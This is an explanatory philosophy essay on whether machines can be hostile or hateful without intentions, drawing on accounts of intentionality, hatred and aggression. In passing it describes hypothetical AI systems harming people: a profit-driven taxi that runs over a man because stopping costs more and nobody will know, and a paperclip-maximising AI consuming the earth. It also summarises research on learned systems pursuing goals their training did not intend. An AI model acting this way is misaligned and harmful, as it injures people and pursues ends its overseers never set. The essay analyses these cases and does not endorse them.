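# Can a machine be hostile or hateful without intentions?

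## The question and the cases that test it

Whether a machine can be hostile or hateful without intentions is a question in the philosophy of mind and in ethics. It arises because people often ascribe ill will to machines, whether joking about a printer or worrying about artificial intelligence (AI), and it is unclear what would make such remarks true. Hatred is a lasting attitude towards a particular target, which the hater regards as bad and wants harmed or gone as an end in itself. Hostility is a broader notion. It is opposition to someone's interests, and it may be an attitude, a way of behaving, a relation between two parties or a feature of a setting, as in a hostile climate.

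The phrase "without intentions" has at least three readings, and the answer depends on which is meant. On the broadest reading, the machine has no beliefs, wants or other mental states about anything. Such a machine cannot hate, because hatred is always hatred of someone or something, though it might still be hostile in the way a climate is. On a narrower reading, the machine has some mental states but no purposes. This leaves room for hatred, since a man can hate a former employer for thirty years without ever planning to do anything about it. On the narrowest reading, the machine has purposes, but harm is not among them. Much of the argument about AI concerns machines of this kind, which hurt people while pursuing some other end.

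A mousetrap's purpose is to kill mice, but it has that purpose only because someone made it or set it to do so. This is a derived purpose, and a machine can have a derived purpose of causing harm without having any intentions.

### Being about something and acting for a purpose

Intentionality is easily confused with intention. Philosophers use it to mean the power of a mental state to be about something or stand for it. A belief about the weather has it, and so does a fear of dogs. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, used hatred as one of his examples, because nobody can hate without hating something. The target need not exist. People admire Sherlock Holmes, and a man can hate conspirators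 he has only imagined.

Intention is much more specific than intentionality, which is the property of being about something. An intention is the purpose with which an agent acts, and it covers both the end and the means the agent chooses. A belief that it will rain is about rain but has no purpose. This distinction affects the argument that a machine cannot hate because it has no intentions. The conclusion follows if nothing in the machine is about anything, but the argument needs another premise if the machine merely acts without a purpose.

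*Intention* (2009), Kieran Setiya's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from three forms that intention takes. A woman may intend to sell her car next month, wash it today with the intention of selling it, and wash it intentionally rather than by accident. Most philosophers of action explain all three by a mental state of intending. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. To decide whether a machine has intentions, someone who thinks of intention as a mental state will look for a state inside the machine, while an Anscombean will look at whether the things it does fit together as steps towards an end.

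Setiya also discusses a case, adapted from Anscombe, in which a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He neither intends nor wants to harm the inhabitants, but on Setiya's account he poisons them intentionally, because he knows what his pumping will do. Showing that an agent had no purpose to harm is therefore not enough to show that the harm was unintentional, let alone innocent.

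Something can also fall between having no mind and having human intentions. The entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fire's activity from a cat's stalking a bird, and both from what people do intentionally, such as making a phone call. A machine without human intentions could be more like the cat or more like the fire.

Aboutness, like purpose, can be derived. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) calls it intrinsic when a state has it regardless of how anyone interprets that state, and derived when it comes from people's interpretation. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the room only because people built the device and use it that way. A wrong reading is therefore a malfunction rather than a mistake by the thermometer. Keshet argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have only derived aboutness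 because they learn statistical relations among words without contact with the things those words refer to.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a network that other researchers trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the network's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues do not think such findings establish understanding, and they are right that tracking a board is far from having a thought about it. But the experiment makes it harder to maintain that a network's states or outputs are about something only because people interpret them that way.

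### Tools, optimisers and learned systems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of an artefact as an object that someone made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. This excludes salamanders and stars, but also a woodcarver's shavings and a stick thrown for a dog. The boundary is not always clear, because a path that people wear into the grass by walking to the vegetable garden looks exactly like one that somebody laid out on purpose.

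A tool, such as a hammer, is an artefact whose purposes come wholly from its makers and users. Writers disagree about how sophisticated a machine can be and still count as one. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for an AI system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argues that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would be able to make its own plans and should not count as a mere tool. The two positions are compatible if they concern different machines. Whether a machine is a tool depends on where its purposes come from, and its intelligence alone does not determine that.

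An objective is a standard that assigns a score to outcomes, such as points in a game or parcels delivered per hour. An optimiser is a system that searches for or selects actions that score highly on some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a stricter definition, which requires the system to run the search internally and explicitly represent the objective. Their example of something that fails this test is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no search. Its designer did the searching earlier, by going through possible designs until one worked. On this definition, nobody can identify an optimiser from its behaviour alone, because the definition depends on the system's internal procedure.

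A learned system gets its abilities from training, while an ordinary program gets them from instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a system as a network of simple units in layers, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the network produces an output for each example. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does a little better on the objective next time. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. They first train a language model to predict text, and later reward answers that people prefer or that pass some check, such as whether a mathematical solution is correct.

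The objective determines which adjustments the algorithm makes, but the finished network need not aim at the objective, or at anything. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, meaning what training shaped it to do, from its goal, meaning what the system itself searches for, if it searches at all. The purpose of a network that sorts photographs is low error, and such a network generally has no goal.

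A trained system that does have a goal may have the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Rewarding the agent for reaching doors gives the same score in these mazes as rewarding it for reaching red things, so training it to reach doors cannot favour an agent that seeks doors over one that seeks red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes but produced humans, some of whom decide not to have children. They offer the comparison as an illustration and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

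Experiments on systems much simpler than a chatbot now provide evidence on this point. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again on a different goal. They then put every agent in new mazes that held two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training. The training objective did not cover these choices, yet they were orderly. One score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Agents also kept favouring features of their first goal after training on the second. These results show coherent pursuit of things the training objective left open. They are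 evidence only about behaviour in a toy setting, though, and a network can make orderly choices without running any internal search.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever in the network recognises and seeks out rubbish, and that the agent will not come to value reward above all else. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. They disagree partly about which algorithms are typical. A program that stores the scoring rule and uses it to plan aims at a high score by construction, while a network that has only been shaped by training may or may not.

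### Seven cases

Seven cases will serve to test claims about hostility and hatred.

- A stone lies on a path, and a walker stubs a toe on it. Nobody made the stone or put it there.
- A landmine lies under a path and explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Soldiers buried it to kill or maim whoever came that way.
- A heat-seeking missile has a sensor that picks up the heat of an aircraft's engines, and it corrects its course as the aircraft turns. A pilot selected the aircraft and fired.
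- A chess engine searches through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move that comes out best. Its opponent loses.
- A self-driving taxi cares only about profit. In a dark, narrow lane its software detects a man lying in the road, and calculates that running him over is cheaper than stopping and that nobody will find out.
- An AI that runs a factory has the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible, and it is far more capable than anyone who might stop it. It converts the earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories.
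- A language model tells a user, in the middle of an ordinary conversation, that it hates them. The user had not asked for anything of the kind.

The taxi comes from *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024), which begins with a human driver, Travis, in the same lane with the same priorities. The paperclip factory comes from Bostrom. Paperclips suit the purpose because they carry little emotional charge, as the LessWrong entry *Paperclip maximizer* points out. A machine that set out to win wars would bring associations of its own. Both stories stipulate the machine's goal. People have to find out what a real learned system pursues, and an engineer who trained a taxi on profit could not simply assume that the taxi's software had come to pursue profit.

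### Sense, truth and usefulness

Suppose a passenger says that the taxi hates pedestrians. Whether the remark makes sense, whether it is true and whether it is useful are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

The question of sense is whether hatred is the kind of thing a machine could have or lack. Someone might hold that "the stone hates me" misapplies the concept of hatred, just as calling a prime number jealous misapplies the concept of jealousy, and so is neither true nor false. If saying that a machine hates someone is always the same mistake, no discovery about how a taxi works could count for or against the passenger's remark. If the remark does make sense, its truth depends on what hatred requires and whether the taxi has it, so such discoveries are evidence.

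The fact that the remark feels natural is poor evidence that it is true. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues cite, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles. The viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear, although nobody thinks the shapes were afraid.

Whether it is useful to attribute intentions to a machine is a further question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the practical way to predict a chess program is to treat it as wanting to protect its queen, which works better than any description of its circuits. He called this strategy the intentional stance. Freire and colleagues take it to involve no commitment about whether the program really wants anything. Dennett at times went further and held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. If he was right, whether an attribution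 is useful for prediction and whether it is true are much more closely related than they seem.

Blame can be useful too. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming an AI system can do much of what blaming a person does, such as registering a protest, signaling commitment to a norm or starting a conversation about what happened. But they concede that this sort of blame can be justified on balance even when its target is not blameworthy. It would still be unfitting, just as amusement is unfitting when a joke is not funny. The same may be true of calling a machine hateful. Calling a dangerous taxi hateful might get it off the road faster than an engineer's report would, even if the description were false. It might also do harm if it taught people to watch for signs of anger, since a machine can run them over without showing any.

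## What hatred requires

Whether the taxi hates pedestrians depends on what hatred is, and people use the word in at least two ways. Salice (2020), in *I hate you. On hatred and its paradigmatic forms*, imagines a woman called Pam who says that she hates John. She may mean only that she dislikes him, as someone might claim to hate baseball or Dublin. Or she may mean that she wants a world without John in it and would help to bring it about if she had the chance. Dislike is common and often openly admitted, but the second attitude, hatred proper, is rare, and Salice suspects that it usually disturbs the person who discovers it in herself. Someone who worries that a machine might hate humanity means hatred proper.

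### Anger, contempt and hatred

Much of what philosophers say about hatred goes back to Aristotle's comparison of hatred and anger in the *Rhetoric*. According to Aristotle, anger comes from something that happened to the angry person and is always directed at an individual, such as Callias or Socrates. He thinks people can hate someone who hasn't harmed them, just because they believe that person is of a certain kind, and can also hate the kind itself, since everyone hates thieves and informers. Aristotle adds that someone who hates wants the hated person not to exist, and that hatred, unlike anger, is painless. Brudholm (2010) points out in *Hatred as an Attitude* that this last remark has puzzled interpreters, because Aristotle also counts hatred as an emotion and it is unclear how an emotion could be painless.

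Salice's story about Pam shows anger and hatred in the same person. At the end of her first year as a tenant, her landlord, John, demands 10 per cent more rent, though the legal limit is 5, and refuses to go below 6. Pam is furious because he has treated her unjustly. A year later he asks for a lawful increase and forbids the Latin lessons she gives at weekends to help pay the rent. She knows he is within his rights, but she now sees him as mean, treacherous and selfish through and through, and she catches herself imagining that she burns his car or kills his cat.

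On Salice's account, Pam is no longer merely angry at John but hates him, because anger concerns what someone did and her attitude concerns who John is. An angry person typically wants the wrongdoer to suffer for what he did and to know why. Pam would be satisfied if lightning struck John, even though he would learn nothing from it.

Brudholm quotes a similar definition from the social theorist Jon Elster. A hates B if A believes that B has an evil character, and this hatred inclines A to end B's existence or make B harmless, for instance by permanent expulsion. An apology can end resentment, because the resentful person objects to what someone did and to the attitude behind it. It does much less to end hatred, because the hater would need evidence that the other person's character had changed. Brudholm also warns against inferring hatred from behaviour. Many things affect what people do,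 so someone may wish another person gone and never act on it.

Contempt is harder to tell from hatred, since both involve looking down on the whole person. According to Vendrell Ferran's *Hate* (2021), someone who feels contempt gradually loses interest in the other person and keeps him at a distance, while someone who hates keeps looking for faults in him and wants him destroyed.

Aurel Kolnai, who in 1935 published one of the first philosophical studies devoted to hatred, distinguished it from fear. He argued that a frightened person destroys a dangerous thing only because there seems to be no other way to be safe, whereas a hater wants the destruction for its own sake. Vendrell Ferran's chapter *Aurel Kolnai* (2020) also reports his view that a hater must take the hated person seriously, as someone powerful, dangerous and responsible for their actions.

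### Hating a person and hating a kind

Aristotle thought that people can hate both individuals and kinds, and philosophers now disagree about which to explain first. Szanto (2021), in *Can it Be or Feel Right to Hate?*, starts with kinds. He distinguishes the target of an emotion from its focus, which is what the person cares about that makes the target matter. When a man fears a dog, the dog is the target and his own safety is the focus, and the focus explains the fear.

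Szanto argues that hatred usually lacks an explanation of this sort, because its focus is blurred. People who hate refugees may say that they care about their country's cultural unity. But this concern does not explain why any particular refugee deserves hatred, and the target keeps shifting between individuals, groups and stereotypes. Since neither the target nor the focus accounts for the strength of the hatred, Szanto attributes it to the haters' commitment to the attitude itself, which they often make together with others who share it.

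In *A Critical Account of the Concept of De-Objectified Hatred*, Mark Losoncz argues that this makes hatred look emptier than it is, because the properties people hate are often quite definite. He thinks one can reconstruct how anti-Semitic hatred, for example, arose from social structures, and that the reconstruction shows something almost rational. He accepts that some hatred has no real content but regards such cases as marginal.

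Salice offers the counterexample of Pam, who hates her landlord, John, as an individual and not as a landlord. When she looks for her next flat, she will be careful about the owner's character, but there is no reason to expect her to hate the new owner too. Her hatred doesn't have a blurred focus either, since she knows that she is afraid for her family's security. Szanto holds that hatred of groups is far more common than hatred like Pam's. Salice answers that frequency proves little. Even if nearly all the world's water were polluted, people would still need to know what water is to understand polluted water.

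Vendrell Ferran thinks Szanto and Salice are each right about some cases, but adds two that fit neither account. Someone may hate liars in general for a clear reason, that they destroy trust. A philosopher may hate a particular colleague for being better at philosophy, without being able to say what is evil about that. Her examples make it doubtful that hatred has a single standard form. But they are consistent with what Szanto and Salice agree on, that hatred is directed at somebody the hater regards as bad.

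### Hate as a way of regarding someone

Vendrell Ferran's own account explains why evidence in the target's favour does so little to change hatred. She classes hatred as a sentiment, like love and admiration, rather than an emotion, like fear. Fear responds to something about its object, such as a dog's teeth. Hatred is a standing way of regarding a whole person, and it makes him appear evil whatever he is like. She deliberately keeps the meaning of "evil" broad. One hater may see the target as dangerous and another as disgusting or treacherous, and someone may even hate a rival for her beauty or intelligence.

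On this account, sentiments last, though people feel them acutely only now and then. A woman who sees her enemy across a restaurant may feel a sharp hatred, but only because she already hated him. Vendrell Ferran concludes that hate is never just a passing episode. Salice allows that it can be, because he thinks hatred can begin as a conscious episode that may or may not last.

### Wanting someone to do badly

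The accounts so far describe hatred mostly by how the hater sees the target, but the philosopher Antti Kauppinen describes it by what the hater wants. *Could you hate a robot?* (Ryland, 2021) quotes a 2015 passage in which he says that if he hates someone, he wants that person to do badly, whether or not he gains by it. He also feels bad when the person does well, and may delight in their misfortune.

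A practical test for hatred is whether someone still wants another person to be harmed when they have nothing to gain from it. A sprinter who hopes that her rival will stumble in the final may just want to win. If she still hopes for it after she has retired, when a fall would no longer benefit her, her wish looks much more like hatred. Economists say that an agent has a spiteful preference if it will accept a loss to make someone else worse off, which is the same idea without the feelings.

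Ryland draws on this and other recent work to give three conditions for a relationship of hate. The hater must want things to go badly for the one she hates. She must regard him as hateworthy by nature, meaning bad or threatening in a way that will not change. And she must keep the hatred going through interaction, either by dealing with him directly or by indirect means, such as looking at his social media profile or talking about him with others who hate him.

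Some psychologists hold that every hater ultimately wants to destroy the target, whether physically, socially or by humiliation. Ryland thinks this is too strong because hatred comes in degrees. Someone who mildly hates a colleague may only want him to be embarrassed in a meeting.

Ryland's condition about interaction is less convincing as a requirement for hatred in general. A man may hate a former employer for thirty years without seeing, hearing or speaking of him, and memory may be enough to sustain the hatred. Ryland treats endurance as part of this condition because she thinks hate lasts only if something maintains it. It is simpler to require that the hatred persist and leave open what sustains it.

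### The five conditions

Taken together, these accounts yield five candidate requirements, and no two of the accounts agree on all of them.

- A target. The hater hates someone or something in particular, whether an individual or a kind. All the accounts require this, although for Szanto the target may keep shifting.
- A negative evaluation. The hater regards the target as bad, and not merely as having done something bad. Elster, Salice, Vendrell Ferran and Ryland all require it. Kauppinen's test does not mention it.
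- A desire for harm for its own sake. The hater wants the target harmed or gone, beyond anything the hater would gain. Kolnai, Kauppinen and Vendrell Ferran are explicit about this. Aristotle and Elster mention only the wish to be rid of the target, and Brudholm leaves it open whether hatred always wants harm for harm's sake.
- Feeling. Kolnai holds that all emotions have a felt, bodily side, and Vendrell Ferran thinks that hate has a feel of its own. Kauppinen builds feelings into his description. Aristotle rules out only pain, and Ryland's three conditions say nothing about feeling.
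- Persistence. Vendrell Ferran requires it, and so in effect does Ryland. Salice does not.

Brudholm has argued in later work, which Szanto quotes, that the evaluation and the desire can each occur without the other. Someone may believe that a murderer is evil and respond with fear, or even compassion, without wishing him dead. People have also taken part in expulsions and killings without believing that their victims were evil.

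The requirement that the harm be wanted for its own sake excludes some of what philosophers have called hatred. Jean Hampton described a moral hatred for people who have identified themselves with an immoral cause. A moral hater wants to hurt such a person partly to deter the cause and defeat it in the name of justice, and she may respect him as an opponent. Szanto objects that hatred aims to eliminate its target, and that nobody can combine this aim with the respect one has for an opponent in a match. He thinks Hampton's moral hatred is hard to distinguish from indignation. If he is right, excluding it is not a problem for the requirement, because it can be called indignation instead.

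### A persecutor, a soldier and a driver

The Israeli court that tried Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, called his hatred "cold and calculated" and said it was aimed at the Jewish people as a whole more than at any individual. Franz Stangl, who had commanded the camp at Treblinka, said his attitude to the Jews had nothing to do with hate, because they were so weak and he had no common ground with them. Stangl had obvious reasons to deny malice, and Brudholm, who quotes both, cautions that such testimony needs interpreting. But Brudholm takes Stangl's words to indicate that people can treat others as objects out of indifference or contempt, without hatred.

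A persecutor who sends people to their deaths and feels nothing could be either of two quite different men. One is a careerist who would ship wheat just as efficiently if his superiors asked for that instead. However monstrous he is, he does not hate his victims, because he does not desire harm for its own sake. The other regards his victims as a blight on the world and wants them gone. He would carry on even if his superiors lost interest and the work began to damage his career. For years he has judged his targets negatively and desired their harm for its own sake, so whether he hates them depends entirely on whether hatred requires feeling.

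A soldier can kill without hating the men he kills. He fires on a trench because he has orders and because the men in it are firing at him. He may be terrified, and he wants to hit them. But he does not think they are bad men, and if the war ended this evening he would be glad to see them go home. He wants their deaths only as a means, and he would not pass Kauppinen's test. Stronger feelings would not turn this into hatred, as Kolnai's remarks about fear suggest.

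A driver who has just been cut off may, for ten seconds, think the other driver is scum and want him dead. He has a target, an evaluation, a desire and plenty of feeling, and a minute later he is thinking about dinner. On Vendrell Ferran's account this cannot be hatred, because no lasting attitude lies behind the outburst. Salice's account might allow it. One way to decide is to ask what would have ended the rage. If the driver would have calmed down on learning that the other man was rushing a child to hospital, he was angry about what the man did, whereas hatred would have been more likely to persist.

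Hatred must be persistent, but it need not last for any set time. If Pam had died an hour after she came to hate John, it would be odd to conclude that she had never hated him. Her attitude would still count as persistent because it was of a kind that would have lasted and did not depend on her mood or on his latest demand.

### Whether hatred needs feeling

In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) sets out a three-step argument that machines cannot have emotions, including hatred, and calls it the naïve argument.

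1. Anything that has emotions must have the capacity to feel.
2. Machines cannot feel.
3. So machines cannot have emotions.

In a more developed version, which Vaidya calls the mature argument, machines cannot feel because feeling requires consciousness and they have no capacity for it. Vaidya writes about what he calls dry machines, whose hardware contains no organic matter. He attacks the premise that emotions depend on feeling, without trying to show that these machines can feel.

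The best-known support for that premise comes from William James, who argued in 1884 that an exciting event immediately changes the body, and that our feeling of those changes is the emotion. If he was right, there is no emotion without the feeling.

Other philosophers, whom Vaidya calls cognitivists, identify emotions with beliefs or judgements. Martha Nussbaum holds that to be angry, a person must believe that someone has willingly done serious damage to her or to someone close to her, and that it would be right to punish him. If she discovers the damage was an accident, her anger should recede. Nussbaum does not think any particular sensation is necessary, so a person whose pulse stays low throughout a bereavement may still be grieving. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have used this view to argue that ChatGPT could have emotions, because nothing prevents it from having the right beliefs.

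Vaidya reaches a similar conclusion by considering meditation and breathing exercises. An angry woman has a judgement that someone wronged her, a feeling, and tension in her body. With practice she can reduce the feeling and the tension while still holding the judgement. Vaidya maintains that she is still angry. Nothing can exist without what is essential to it, so neither the feeling nor the tension can be essential to anger. That leaves the judgement, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not make one.

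Vaidya rejects the reply that each change in feeling produces a new kind of anger, with its own essential feeling. If that were so, a person would have a new emotion every time her heart rate dropped slightly, even if she noticed no difference. Vaidya also accepts that a person can be angry when she feels nothing and her body is completely calm, though someone might object that she is then not angry at all. On his view, she still has her judgement and may act on it later, when the situation is more suitable.

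Vaidya also needs judgement to be possible without experience. He relies on Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to see red or taste tea, and access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can pick up a pen there when an experimenter presses them to try. Critics point out that they do not reach for the pen until prompted, which suggests that action depends on how things seem. Vaidya replies that this may hold only for creatures like us. A self-driving car can represent a person on a crossing as a probability and stop, although there is nothing it is like to be the car.

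The example of the meditating woman does not quite refute the naïve argument. The argument's first premise requires only the capacity to feel, and she has that capacity, since she is using her skill to quieten a feeling. A counterexample would have to be something that is angry but could never feel, and the dispute is about whether such a thing is possible. Even Vaidya's most accomplished meditator, Carlos, only comes close to feeling nothing. Another difficulty is that the judgement can remain after the anger has gone. A man may believe that a teacher deliberately wronged him fifty years ago and deserved to be punished for it, yet no longer be angry.

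Hatred is easier than anger to distinguish from a mere opinion, because it involves a desire as well as a judgement. A woman who thinks her neighbour evil and has wanted him ruined for twenty years might give up her holidays to make sure his business fails, though she would gain nothing by it. She would clearly have more than an opinion about him. It is also easier to imagine her doing this calmly than to imagine calm rage. Vaidya thinks that machines could have anger but not rage, because rage essentially involves a felt state, and hatred seems closer to anger in this respect.

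Those who think hatred does have a feel disagree about what that feel is. Salice connects it with powerlessness, since Pam has no leverage over John. Vendrell Ferran answers that a xenophobe may feel superior to the foreigners he hates. She describes a mixture of feeling threatened or belittled and feeling superior to the other person, which can make hate unpleasant at one moment and enjoyable at the next. Szanto, however, thinks hating has no special feel, although he still counts hatred as an affective attitude.

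None of these theories needs to say that a hater is always feeling something. A man who hates his brother still hates him while asleep. But a hater may need to be able to feel. One common theory holds that hate is a disposition to have various emotions about someone, such as anger when he appears and pleasure when he fails. If emotions themselves involve feeling, this theory implies that a being that could feel nothing would have no such disposition, and so could not hate.

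The best reason to doubt this is the persecutor who wants his victims gone. The psychologist Robert Sternberg recognises a "cold hate" consisting only of a settled, devaluing view of the target. Vendrell Ferran objects that this is really contempt. Her objection holds for devaluation alone, but by her own criteria it does not fit the persecutor, because he wants his victims destroyed for its own sake, not just kept at a distance.

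Nobody has shown that hatred requires feeling, and it is probably better to treat feeling as a normal but not necessary part of it. If the persecutor turned out never to have been able to feel anything, that would be strange, but his view of his victims and what he wanted for them would be unchanged. Some philosophers will still want to reserve the word "hatred" for beings that feel. They would then have to say that he does not hate the people he is trying to wipe out, which is a serious objection to their definition.

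A machine's lack of feelings would not rule out hatred. To hate, the machine would need to regard a target as bad and have a lasting desire to see that target harmed as an end in itself. A language model's internal representation of an emotion does not by itself amount to either.

### Who can hate, and whom one can hate

In a passage that Salice quotes, David Hume wrote that people can properly direct hatred and vengeance only at beings "endow'd with thought and consciousness". Hume is describing whom it is proper to hate and does not discuss here who can hate. The passage therefore does not prove that machines without consciousness cannot hate.

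Someone who can be hated may be unable to hate. A newborn baby is conscious, so Hume's restriction does not exclude hating it, but a newborn cannot hate anyone. The opposite case is possible if the standard for who can be hated is stricter. Kolnai thought that a hater holds the hated person responsible, and Salice thinks that a hater must at least take the target to be a moral agent. A man might hate his neighbour while having delusions that leave him with no responsibility for what he does. On these views, the neighbour cannot hate him back if she understands his condition.

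Philosophers also disagree about whether people can hate things. According to Kolnai, people can hate only persons and spiritual entities. Szanto rejects Hampton's suggestion that a person can literally hate spinach or the weather, but he thinks it may be right to hate a corporation that systematically harms people. Brudholm finds it perfectly intelligible that someone might really hate an animal, a thing or a condition of life. He also quotes an 86-year-old woman who told a younger survivor of the Omarska camp in Bosnia that the perpetrators were not worth her hatred, because they were "only machines for murdering people".

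Ryland argues that people could hate robots, and that this would matter morally if some robots could be wronged. One of her examples is the Campaign Against Sex Robots, which began in 2015. She reads its arguments as implying that all such robots should be eliminated, and she takes this to show hatred. But the campaigners object because they think the robots encourage men to treat women as objects. Someone who wants a product banned for the harm it does to other people wants it gone as a means of preventing that harm, much as the soldier wants to hit the men in the trench. Ryland herself accepts that one can want a building destroyed without hating it.

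A campaigner who still wanted the robots destroyed after learning that they did no harm would be better evidence of hatred, but only of hatred in the campaigner. Ryland explicitly sets aside the question of whether a robot could hate a human, and points out that hate, like love, can go unreturned.

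## Kinds of hostility that do not need hatred

A pedestrian might be right to call the profit-driven taxi hostile even if it hates nobody, because hostility need not meet the conditions of hatred. The word "hostile" can describe a neighbour's attitude, a shove in a crowd, a relation between two armies or a climate. These four senses have very different requirements, since a climate can be hostile without having the kind of view about someone that a hostile neighbour must have.

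### A hostile attitude

Psychologists often use "hostility" for an attitude, but they disagree about what that attitude includes. Emelin and Enikolopov (2025), in *Hostility and Cognitive Complexity*, trace one common scheme to Arnold Buss, who in the 1960s divided aggression into an emotional part (anger), a behavioural part (physical or verbal attacks) and a cognitive part (hostility). They define hostility as a stable view of the world and other people as mostly dangerous. *The anterior midcingulate cortex as a neural node underlying hostility* cites a World Health Organization definition that also includes a desire to harm a person or group.

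A man can have the outlook without the desire to injure. If he thinks his neighbours are all out to cheat him, he has a lasting negative view of them, but he may only want to be left alone. In that case he is hostile to them without hating them. A hostile attitude can also have a target that isn't a person and can't be injured, as in "hostile to new ideas", a phrase in Merriam-Webster's entry for *hostile*.

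In *Uncovering the hierarchical structure of self-reported hostility*, van Teffelen, Lobbestael and colleagues (2020) gave questionnaires to 376 people, including 29 patients with clinically relevant hostility, and analysed which answers went together. The answers first divided into hostile thoughts and aggressive behaviour. A finer analysis split the thoughts into angry feelings and a component the researchers labelled "hostile intent". That label is misleading if it suggests a plan to hurt someone, because the component correlated at 0.92 with a scale whose items include "Other people always seem to get the breaks", and a person can agree with that without intending to do anything.

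A hostile attitude also affects what people notice. Emelin and Enikolopov describe eye-tracking research in which aggressive people looked longer than others at non-hostile information, apparently because it did not fit their expectations. So a hostile attitude, like hatred, involves mental states about something, such as a negative view of a target and expectations about what the target will do. But the outlook Emelin and Enikolopov define does not obviously require feeling.

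### Behaviour aimed at harm

Social psychologists define aggression by what the aggressor intends and believes. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines it as behaviour directed towards another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm. The aggressor must also believe that the behaviour will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. A punch that misses is still aggression. A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it hurts but is not being aggressive, because the dentist believes the patient wants the treatment. Accidental harm is not aggression either, so a car that hits someone when its brakes fail is not aggressive.

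Psychologists traditionally divided aggression into two kinds. Hostile aggression was an impulsive, angry reaction to provocation, and its ultimate aim was to hurt the target. Instrumental aggression was premeditated and served some other goal, such as money. Neither kind requires hatred. A mugger may hit a man for his money without hating him. A driver who rams another car in a ten-second rage commits hostile aggression, but his rage may be too brief to count as hatred.

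Bushman and Anderson argued in 2001 that psychologists should give up this division, partly because many aggressive acts have mixed motives. A man who hits someone for insulting him may want both to hurt him and to discourage others from doing the same. They also argued that the division confuses an act's purpose with how the aggressor came to do it. It treats harm done in anger as automatic and harm done for gain as calculated, but a woman can plan her revenge for months, and a practised bully can grab another child's lunch money almost without thinking.

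In their 2002 review, Anderson and Bushman distinguish immediate goals from ultimate ones. Robbery and assault both count as aggression because the offender intends harm as an immediate goal, but a robber's ultimate goal is usually money, while an assailant's is usually to do harm.

The old division has survived, usually as "reactive" and "proactive" aggression, and some evidence supports it. Reidy and colleagues cite research finding that offenders with a history of instrumental aggression were more psychopathic than those with a history of only hostile aggression. Maneiro, Argudo and Gómez-Fraguela (2022), in *Distinctiveness of Reactive and Proactive Aggression from a Variable- and Person-based Approach*, studied 231 juvenile offenders and 321 other young people. Their statistical analysis supported treating the two kinds of aggression as distinct factors. But when they grouped the young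 people, they found one group with little aggression, one with moderate reactive aggression and one with a mixture, but none that was purely proactive. The motives seem to be different, even though the same people often have both.

Bushman and Anderson's criticism helps when the possible aggressor is a machine. If hostile aggression had to be angry and impulsive, a machine without anger could never commit it. But a machine that intended harm as an end would qualify, however calmly it acted, if hostile aggression is defined by its ultimate goal. It would still need that intention and the relevant beliefs.

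Some hostile behaviour falls short of aggression. Someone who takes the last chocolate biscuit and leaves only plain ones does not injure the next person in the queue, but may do it to show contempt. *Social Hostility in Soccer and Beyond* calls this sort of choice-limiting behaviour "a bark rather than a bite". Its aim is weaker than that of aggression, but the person must still understand how the choice will affect someone else.

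### Enemies who do not hate each other

Two people can be enemies without either thinking the other is bad. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes started from the idea that people are roughly equal in ability, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Hobbes thought they did this mainly to preserve themselves.

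Fear can have the same effect as competition. A man with good land can expect others to come and take it, so he may decide it is safest to overpower them first. Hobbes argued that even people who would be content with little have to do this, because a few others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their own security requires. He also thought that people fight for reputation, over a word or a smile that seems to undervalue them. This is closer to ill will, but the offended man does damage in order to get respect.

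Fear can produce an attack that nobody wants. Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to attack or hold back, and each cares only about being safe. Peace is worth 3 to each of them. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 2 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Let p be the probability that one neighbour assigns to the other attacking. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − p) on average, and attacking is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, so attacking is better whenever p is greater than one half. Both neighbours would prefer peace, and neither gains from the other's suffering as such, but each will attack if sufficiently afraid of the other.

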